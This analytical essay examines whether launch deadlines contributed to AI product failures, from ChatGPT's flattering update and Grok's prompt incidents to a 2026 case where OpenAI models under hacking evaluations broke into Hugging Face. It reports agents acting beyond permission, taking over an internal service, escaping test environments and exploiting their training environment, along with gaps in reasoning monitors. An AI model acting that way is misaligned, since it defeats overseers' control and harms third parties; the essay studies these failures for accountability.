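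The A/B test gave OpenAI only limited support for overruling its testers, because users were comparing answers without knowing how the chatbot behaved in general. A person who gets a compliment on a business plan can't easily tell that the chatbot would have praised any plan. OpenAI still had a reasonable case for its choice. Overruling hundreds of millions of people because a few employees dislike a chatbot's manner is paternalistic, and many users did want a warmer ChatGPT. When GPT-5 arrived with less flattery, some complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later concluded that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, and it promised to let testers' doubts block future launches.

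### GPT-4 in Bing

HH's testers had no formal power to stop the launch. Former OpenAI staff say that in an earlier case, Microsoft bypassed a body that did have a formal role.

Microsoft and OpenAI ran the Deployment Safety Board together and set up its processes in 2021. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 description of its safety policies that the board reviewed models that reached certain levels of capability before their "first release or downstream deployment". GPT-4 was among the models it reviewed.

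In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that this review had come too late. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

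Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this when the story came out. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

More people have since supported Kokotajlo's account. A 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India (Business Today, *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster*, 2025). The independent members of OpenAI's board of directors learned of the test informally. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

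Campbell's testimony is stronger evidence than an interview, because lying in court is a crime and OpenAI's lawyers could question her. But she and Kokotajlo may have heard the story from the same colleagues. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in India.

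A user in India reported hostile replies from Microsoft's chatbot on 23 November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). That was about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so pressure to keep up with ChatGPT's success can't be why Microsoft started the trial. It is also unclear which model produced the replies, because Microsoft said in February 2023 that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models", Semafor reported.

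Whichever model it was, the user complained more than two months before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing in February 2023. Soon after the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The Indian trial had already produced a sign of trouble, much as the vibe check had with HH.

The wider launch gives more reason to suspect haste. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, a summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. If so, Microsoft overrode a warning from the company that knew the model best while trying to beat Google. But a warning about risk is weaker evidence of schedule pressure than a request for more time, and the summary doesn't show that Microsoft refused such a request.

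Campbell said that the model posed no great risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her objection is sound if the trial used GPT-4, because the people in India were members of the public and Microsoft's own description required a review before the first deployment. Microsoft could argue that a small trial is a check on a product rather than a release. By 2025, OpenAI was running its safety checks before giving a new model to even a small group of users.

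Other testimony suggests that people inside OpenAI couldn't always tell whether a model had been through its safety review. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

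*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes a similar problem on the board of directors. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A written list of approvals, open to the directors and senior staff, would have let Toner and Murati check what had been approved.

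## Changes and tests that the launch review did not cover

Companies build their launch reviews around new models and big features. Between launches, engineers keep changing live products, often by editing the system prompt, and researchers run new models inside the company long before anyone proposes to release them. If the company doesn't count these changes and tests as releases, they don't have to pass a launch review, so a safety board can miss a failure even if it keeps perfect records of its approvals.

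Each small change is usually safer than a launch, but companies make so many that together they can be riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company launches four models a year, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault, and makes 200 small changes, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one serious fault in a year is 34% for the launches and 87% for the small changes. To bring the small changes down to 34%, the company would have to cut the chance of a fault to about 0.2% per change. It can't spend weeks testing all 200, and most don't need it. A quick check on every change would be enough, provided that staff can't bypass it and there is a rule for deciding which changes get more testing.

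### Grok's system prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to public posts on Musk's social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change.

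xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). If an employee can edit the live prompt without a reviewer's approval, the process depends on everyone choosing to follow it.

xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, and would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

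Nothing suggests that a deadline contributed to the May incident. The change was not a planned release, and xAI said that it broke company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible. Blameless reviews normally leave out names, but a useful one would still explain what access the person had and why the system let the change through.

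xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are right, staff bypassed the review twice in about three months, so whatever xAI did after the first incident had not closed the gap.

### The posts of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's replies on X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the update had accidentally brought in "a set of deprecated instructions", which were no longer supposed to be in use.

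Engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which cause a fault. Willison (2025) reprints their findings. xAI blamed three lines of the prompt. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and the second told it to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

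These instructions would probably have looked fairly harmless in an ordinary offline evaluation, because a test question about history or cooking has no hostile tone for Grok to copy. In a thread full of antisemitic jokes, the same instructions encourage Grok to join in. To find the fault before users did, testers would have had to give Grok real threads from X, including hostile ones.

xAI may have kept its May promise and still had this failure. It had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but in July the prompt changed because of an update to other code, and xAI did not describe that update as unauthorised. Perhaps someone reviewed the code without noticing which instructions it would bring in. It is also possible that the new checks didn't apply to this code, or that xAI had not finished building them.

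Publishing the prompt has a similar weakness, because outsiders can comment only on the public file and won't see any instructions that other code adds afterwards. After the July posts, xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system and said it would publish the new prompt. A more general safeguard would be to compare the full text that reaches the model before and after every update to any part of the code. A program can do that in seconds and alert a person if the text is different.

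Monitoring didn't end the episode quickly either. xAI said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. The episode began at 11 p.m. and lasted sixteen hours, until 3 p.m., so if the company was using Pacific time, Grok stayed online for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. The promised monitoring team could have helped only if it also had the power to switch Grok off.

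The timing of the posts gives some reason to suspect haste, but it is the only evidence. They appeared days before xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, and on 4 July Musk had announced that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Staff preparing a launch may have less time to check changes to the existing product. However, no one has reported that xAI skipped a planned check in July or refused a request for more time, or that the faulty update was connected to Grok 4.

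The new model may have influenced how xAI explained the failure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the company blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model. But Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right. The ablations showed that Grok misbehaved when the three lines were present, but they didn't show that every model would respond to those lines by praising Hitler. If training had left the model inclined to do so, deleting the lines would hide the fault without removing it.

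xAI's instruction to keep replies engaging also suggests growth pressure, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update. But the instruction was an old one that staff had apparently already dropped, so it is better evidence of the company's earlier aims than of its aims that July.

xAI called the July posts an isolated incident. The technical cause may have been new, but this was the third time in less than six months that the company had blamed Grok's behaviour on a change to its instructions that should not have happened.

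### Sexualised images

Around the start of January 2026, users of X asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, and Grok often did so. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that showed real people in revealing clothing.

None of the promises from 2025 would have prevented this. They covered unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions, but in January Grok was following users' requests with a feature that xAI had released on purpose. Reviewing and publishing the prompt would have helped only if the prompt had ruled out such image edits. The obvious safeguard was to limit what the tool could do with pictures of people, much as Google's testers had wanted for Gemini two years earlier.

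This failure is also harder to blame on lack of time than the one in July. Using image tools to undress people was already a well-known form of abuse, and a red team could have tried it on the first day. Either nobody tested for it, or someone did and the company released the feature anyway. The first restriction let paying customers keep using the feature, which suggests that X was reluctant to give it up but doesn't favor either explanation.

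### Anthropic's server faults

A live product can also get worse even if nobody changes the model or its prompt. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the software chose the next word.

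The bug that misdirected requests began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers unintentionally made the bug worse with a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not picked up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A made-up test of 1,000 questions shows why a small fault of this kind is hard to see. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of the answers right, and sending a question to the wrong server spoils half of the answers that would have been right. Then

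fall in the score = share of questions misdirected × 80% × 50%

With 0.8% of questions misdirected, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Chance typically moves the score on a test of this size by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. With 16% misdirected, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see only if the test runs on the servers that customers use. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

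Anthropic did not blame a deadline, and there is little reason to suspect one. Engineers make such changes every week, and they would still make them if the company delayed its next model by a month. Anthropic's postmortem is also more informative than xAI's explanations because it covers both how the faults arose and why the company's checks missed them. xAI identified the lines that caused the July posts but focused on the faulty instructions rather than on how they got past review. Anthropic's faults were easier to discuss openly, though, because a server bug is less embarrassing than a chatbot that praises Hitler, and no manager had to explain a controversial decision.

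### What OpenAI's staff knew before July 2026

Internal tests can do harm before there is a product to launch. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI explained in a technical report that it runs such tests before release, to decide what safeguards a model needs. The tests therefore come before the launch decision. Testers also switch off some of the safeguards that protect customers so they can measure a model's full ability, which leaves the model less restrained than it will be in the finished product.

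The report, published on 26 August, contains a partial record of what staff saw and did. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with computer tools. They first gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent behaving in ways it was not allowed to | The report describes no response | About six weeks before the break-in |
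| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They shut the service down, revoked the agents' access and made repairs | 6 days before |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed the evaluations | 4 days before |
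| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations | 8 days after |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own models until 20 July.

The advice of 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time, though it looks bad in hindsight. A test of hacking skills is likely to set off security alarms, so staff who trace an alarm to such a test can easily conclude that the test is working as planned. To recognise a problem, they would have needed to know which behaviour was part of the test. The report does not give the on-call staff's reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

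By 5 July agents had taken over one of the company's own services, which made the on-call staff's benign interpretation much harder to defend. OpenAI still resumed the evaluations two days later. The leaders handling the response had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but according to the report they had not grasped the importance of the behaviour another team had seen in May. That team's information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

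An outside investigator would most want to ask about the decision to restart. Someone at OpenAI must have judged that two days of repairs were enough. They may have trusted the repairs, or another team may have been waiting for the results. The public record doesn't include a request for a longer pause or a message from anyone who wanted the tests finished by a certain date.

OpenAI accepts that it reacted too slowly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, says that they "should have", which admits a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity. The post also says that weaknesses in how staff responded to early warning signs and passed them on contributed to the incident. OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can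 approve restarting it, which implies that the old rules were unclear.

News coverage emphasized the missed warnings more than OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put them in its headline, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the company still had not disclosed everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. That is a serious gap for studying deadline pressure, because a log can show that an evaluation continued after an alert, but finding out whether employees were worried about falling behind requires their messages or their own accounts.

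*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that investigations that focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions "risk building the company's defense for it". Most of OpenAI's report concerns the models and the security of the company's computers. Engineers need that material to prevent a repeat, but it also makes the incident look like something the agents did to OpenAI, although people at the company chose to run the tests, continue them and restart them.

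### The employees' emails

A month after OpenAI published its report, The New York Times revealed that two employees had emailed warnings about monitoring and that executives had replied by citing the release schedule. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response to the warnings.

OpenAI mentions neither the emails nor a launch date in its report or blog post, and it does not list schedule pressure among the causes. The omission is only weak evidence that the schedule didn't matter, because the company says the report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

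The employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later confirmed a gap there. The company had software that read models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, and it already covered many of the most important training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents. But OpenAI acknowledges in the blog post that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Since the company already had the software, the gap looks like a result of priorities more than of technology.

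OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate what the monitoring available at the time could have done, because the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation, when it knew what had happened. An older version might have raised the alarm later or not at all. Staff would also have had to act on the alarm, and they had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

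The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes the Times article in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). According to the summary, the two employees said that staff had raised concerns about the tests for months and that the company had either ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many everyday security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. The article does not say which executives answered the emails.

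Replying for the company, spokesman Drew Pusateri also pointed to internal channels for raising concerns. He said the company was improving its practices as models became more capable but recognised that it had to move faster. He added that it had slowed some development to strengthen security. According to 凤凰网, he neither confirmed nor denied that executives had cited the release schedule.

This is some of the best evidence of schedule pressure in any of these cases because reporters saw messages written before the failure. People who describe a warning afterwards may remember it as clearer than it was. The claim that nothing improved is weaker because it rests on the word of the two employees, who may not have known about every security measure. It's also unclear exactly what they had asked for. If they wanted the monitoring software extended to every test, OpenAI turned down the safeguard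 that it now says would have helped. Executives could more easily have set aside a more general complaint.

Other insiders describe a more open company. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that until then, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. All three were in dispute with the company when they wrote, so their praise of its earlier culture carries some weight, although it also helps their argument that the firings changed that culture. Their account doesn't contradict the emails, because the two employees were able to raise their concern with top executives but had no power to make anyone act on it.

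Some of OpenAI's security problems seem to predate any 2026 deadline. Five people told reporters that staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The article, prompted by the discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room, covers the company's security in general, so it is limited evidence of how OpenAI tested its models. But if managers had given security a low priority for years, moving one launch date would not have changed much. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, described growth pressure as much as schedule pressure when he told the Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors.

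Models have also misbehaved in tests at other organisations. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped from internal test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute has no product to launch, so models can exceed their instructions without a launch deadline. A deadline better explains what people do, such as how closely they watch a test and how readily they stop it.

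### A model that OpenAI never planned to release

Most of the activity in July came from a research model that, according to the technical report, only a few staff used and that was "not intended for release". The incident is hard to blame on a launch date, mainly because this model didn't have one.

OpenAI had at first described the model differently, referring in its 21 July announcement to "an even more capable pre-release model", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Most readers would take this to mean a model that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI may have meant only that the model had not been released, in which case the two descriptions agree. The later description is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and came after a long investigation. It also benefits OpenAI by separating the incident from its products.

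A release schedule could still have affected the tests indirectly. Months before July, the employees had warned about OpenAI's newest models in general, and executives responded by discussing models they did plan to release. If the company decided not to add monitoring because it would slow those models down, research models tested with the same systems would have gone unmonitored too. This explanation fits the emails and OpenAI's report, but no published document confirms it.

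GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, though its part was much smaller. It is more directly linked to a product, because OpenAI sells a version of it to customers. METR had already received the final version in June, so the July tests were probably not delaying its launch. OpenAI was also preparing its next model, Astra, and a research model from the Astra family was involved in a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The company says this model, too, was never meant for release.

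The evidence therefore links the release schedule more strongly to weak monitoring than to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. With another month before its next launch, OpenAI might have extended its monitoring to these tests, if executives had been willing to use the time that way. But the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue in June would still have had to decide whether the alert was serious without knowing what another team had seen in May.

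A research model can also be riskier to run than a product. It may be just as capable, but engineers have less reason to train it to behave well with customers or to surround it with safeguards. OpenAI's launch review would never have examined this model. The company has since added controls that apply before a model leaves research, so someone checks whether it is safe to run even if no team has proposed releasing it.

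## How far the reviews show that deadlines caused the failures

The Hugging Face incident mainly involved a model with no launch date, yet it has some of the best evidence of schedule pressure. Bard had a 100-day deadline, and Google never withdrew it. The table compares these two cases with eight others. It also gives the source of any outside evidence, because an internal document is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, and an unproved claim in a lawsuit is weaker than both.

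| Case | Launch to withdrawal | Cause the company named | Does its review blame a deadline? | Outside evidence of schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Under 16 hours | An oversight about one kind of attack | No | None |
| Galactica, 2022 | 3 days | None | No review | Named witness: the team wanted to be first, but no set date |
| Bard, 2023 | Not withdrawn | None | No review | Named witness on the deadline; documents and anonymous witnesses on staff doubts |
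| Gemini's images, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Tuning for variety, and too much caution | No | Anonymous witnesses: testers asked for more time |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Not withdrawn | None | No review | Anonymous witnesses on the one-week test; allegation of a refused request |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | 4 days | Several training changes combined | No | None for a date; anonymous witnesses on growth |
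| Grok, May 2025 | Not stated | Unauthorised prompt change | No | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Old instructions in a code update | No | Only the timing, days before Grok 4 |
| Claude, August 2025 | No withdrawal; faults lasted weeks | Three server bugs | No | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No launch; 12 days from restarting tests to halting them | Failures of alignment and security | No | Document: staff emails; executives cited the release schedule |

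Companies published explanations in seven of the ten cases and did not blame a deadline in any of them. Public information about the deadlines comes from interviews, leaks and lawsuits.

All three cases without a company review have some evidence of hurry. Of the seven with a review, only Gemini's image generator and the Hugging Face incident have evidence beyond a coincidence of timing. Companies may be leaving deadlines out of their reviews, or the failures they review may mostly have had other causes. Ten cases are too few to tell which, especially as reporters did not investigate them all equally. Anthropic's server bugs, for example, attracted much less attention than ChatGPT's flattery.

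### What each side gains from its explanation

A company that blames a failure on a launch date rather than a bug admits that someone chose not to wait, which helps anyone suing it. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. If OpenAI's own report had mentioned a release schedule, the state's lawyers would surely have quoted it.

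Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a technical explanation. They can fix a bug and announce the repair, but they will face the same deadline pressure at the next launch.

OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Its willingness to disclose such an embarrassing fault makes its silence about the schedule a little more informative, although a training fault is easier to trace than an executive's reasons for a decision.

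The attorneys general of California and Florida are suing OpenAI and want to show that it acted deliberately, so neither is a neutral witness. California's Rob Bonta wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's James Uthmeier said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings.

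Former staff have reasons to emphasise haste, since an employee who asked for more time and was refused looks better if the deadline caused the failure. Reporters also hear more from people who objected to the schedule than from people who thought it was fine.

Managers and workers can sincerely disagree about whether there was schedule pressure. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia investigation, as calling this disagreement at NASA "a complete miscommunication as to what the truth was". A manager may see no pressure because they would have moved the date if asked, while staff who have never seen a date move may think it pointless to ask.

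An invented example shows how little a silent review proves. Suppose deadlines contribute to half of all failures. When a deadline did contribute, the company leaves it out of its review 95% of the time. When it didn't, the company never mentions one. Then

chance that a deadline contributed, after a silent review = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%

The review has barely changed the estimated probability that a deadline mattered. A complaint from former staff can be almost as weak as evidence. If former staff complain of haste after 80% of the failures in which a deadline mattered and after 50% of the others, a complaint raises that probability from 50% to only 62%.

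### The launches that nobody reviewed

Companies write post-incident reviews only after something goes wrong, so even honest reviews would leave out most launches. Suppose a company makes 100 launches, ten of them fail, and an investigator finds that the company rushed six of the ten. To judge whether rushing made failure more likely, the investigator would also need to know how many of the 90 successful launches were rushed.

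| Rushed launches out of 100 | Failure rate when rushed | Failure rate when not rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 of 30, or 20% | 4 of 70, or 6% |
| 60 | 6 of 60, or 10% | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| 80 | 6 of 80, or 7.5% | 4 of 20, or 20% |

The same ten reviews could be consistent with rushing more than tripling the risk of failure, making no difference, or being associated with fewer failures. Rushed launches might fail less often if companies rush only small updates. OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward during its code red, and it did not withdraw the model. Estimating the effect of rushing would require counting launches like that too, but companies don't usually write postmortems about them.

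The table of ten cases also has the opposite problem, because a company may never explain the faults in a rushed product that wasn't bad enough to withdraw.

NASA miscounted in a similar way before it lost Columbia. A slide at an October 2002 briefing listed three documented cases in which a large piece of foam had come off one part of the shuttle's fuel tank, a rate of about 3% over more than 100 flights. After the accident, investigators rechecked the launch pictures and found seven cases, including Columbia's own, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures. The real rate was about 10%. NASA had in effect counted flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss.

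OpenAI may have a larger set of failures to compare. California's complaint says the company recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The report on Hugging Face covers a small part of that history. Investigators could learn more from a list of the monitoring running each time and how soon the next release was due, but they would also need the same details for tests that went well. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

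### When the pressure is real but more time would not have helped

Proving that staff were under pressure does not prove that the pressure caused the failure. Extra time prevents a failure only if three things happen, so

chance that extra time prevents the failure = chance that staff run the missing check × chance that the check finds the fault × chance that the company acts on it

If the first figure is 80% and each of the others is 50%, the result is 20%. Four in five such failures would then have happened without the deadline pressure, even though the complaints about the schedule were true.

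The main reason to doubt that deadlines caused the failures differs by case. With GPT-4o, longer tests for catastrophic risks might not have found the harms described in the families' lawsuits. With Bard and the Hugging Face attack, the company had already carried on despite earlier warnings, so it might not have acted on another.

A deadline can also make a company less likely to act on problems it finds in testing, because acting means missing the date. A company could therefore run every planned test in full and still launch a faulty product because of the schedule. An investigator who checks only whether the tests took place would overlook the deadline's effect.

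Tight deadlines and failures can also share a cause, such as a company's low priority on safety. California's complaint treats growth and rapid development as parts of one culture. That may be accurate, but it makes it harder to tell which affected a particular decision.

### Records that would settle a case

A dated test plan, any requests for delay and the answers to them could largely settle whether a deadline mattered. The plan needs to predate the argument about timing, and it should list the tests, how long each would take and which results would stop the launch. An investigator can then compare it with what the testers did. Without a plan, someone can claim afterwards that a test was essential or that nobody had intended to run it.

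A request for delay is useful evidence when it specifies the fault the person feared and the time they wanted. "We need another week to test long conversations about suicide" is much better evidence than "this feels rushed". The managers' answer matters just as much, because they may have good reasons to refuse, such as knowing that another team has already run the test or that the feature won't be part of the launch.

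In the invented example, suppose investigators find a refusal that cites the launch date in 20% of the failures that a deadline contributed to and in 2% of the others. Finding one raises the estimated probability that a deadline contributed from 50% to 91%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 45%, because most failures that a deadline contributed to have no such refusal either.

The same records could also clear a company of rushing. If the testers completed a sensible plan and told a later inquiry that they hadn't wanted more time, the deadline would be a poor explanation for the failure.

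None of the ten cases has all three records publicly available. The Hugging Face incident comes closest, with warnings and an answer but no published test plan.

### How the Columbia board examined a launch date

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board showed what an inquiry can learn with better access. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle and its seven crew members were lost on 1 February. The board first looked for a physical cause. NASA employees then volunteered information about a deadline more than a year after Columbia's flight.

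NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. To meet that date, it had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep its promises. Columbia was not flying to the station, but the same managers and workers had to prepare all the shuttles.

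The board found evidence of the pressure in NASA's planning documents. Shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered how many days they had to spare before Node 2. A December 2002 chart listed steps managers had taken to recover time, including reducing the requirements for structural inspections. The station programme had also cut back some of its testing. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 date.

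In September 2002 an email moved several other flights but said that the Node 2 launch "remains 2/19/04". By December the managers' own estimate was that Node 2 would be one to two months late, yet the target stayed the same. The software researchers' measure of time pressure gives a surprisingly low figure here. The managers had about 14 months and thought they needed 15 or 16, so

pressure = (15 − 14) / 15 = 0.07, or (16 − 14) / 16 = 0.13

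The figure is low because the estimate already assumed work on holidays, a third shift of workers, and skipping or postponing some tests that NASA had once considered requirements. An outsider who saw only the two dates would have badly underestimated the pressure.

The board then connected the schedule to a decision about foam. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a shuttle's tank, and NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. That would have required someone to fix the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier known loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly. This time, managers asked for a study of the cause by 5 December, although the next flight was due on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

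The managers had a reason to keep flying. If the November flight had slipped beyond early December, astronauts on the station would have exceeded their 180-day limit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Linda Ham, a senior manager, had attended the meeting that accepted the reasoning for that flight. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote in an email that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is".

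This is very strong evidence that NASA was under schedule pressure, but the board was cautious about what the pressure caused. It concluded that the commitment to the date influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Five of the seven known foam losses from that part of the tank had happened by 1994, years before NASA adopted the Node 2 date. Managers had already grown used to foam loss because the shuttles kept returning safely, and the deadline gave them another reason not to reconsider the risk.

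Investigators with this much evidence could say only "may well", so a newspaper story or a company's blog post is unlikely to justify a stronger claim about an AI launch.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The Columbia board got its evidence because it had unusual powers. NASA set up the board within about 90 minutes of losing contact with the shuttle, under an emergency plan dating from the 1986 Challenger accident. The members decided that their original terms did not make them independent enough and had NASA rewrite the terms. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003), they obtained their own staff, budget and records, and could publish minority reports. They sent NASA more than 600 written requests for information or action. The member who made a request could send it back if the answer was unsatisfactory.

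OpenAI chose which investigators to invite after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at the company for six days. They describe their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The figures for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's staff, interviews and documents come from its *Executive Summary*.

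| | Columbia board, 2003 | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nearly seven months | Six days on site, over three visits |
| People | 13 members and more than 120 staff | Three researchers |
| Subject | The physical cause and NASA's decisions, budget and culture | What the models did and how they reasoned |
| Main evidence | More than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from agents |
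| Control over the text | The board, apart from witnesses' confidentiality | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms |
| Money | Separate budget under the chairman's control | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |

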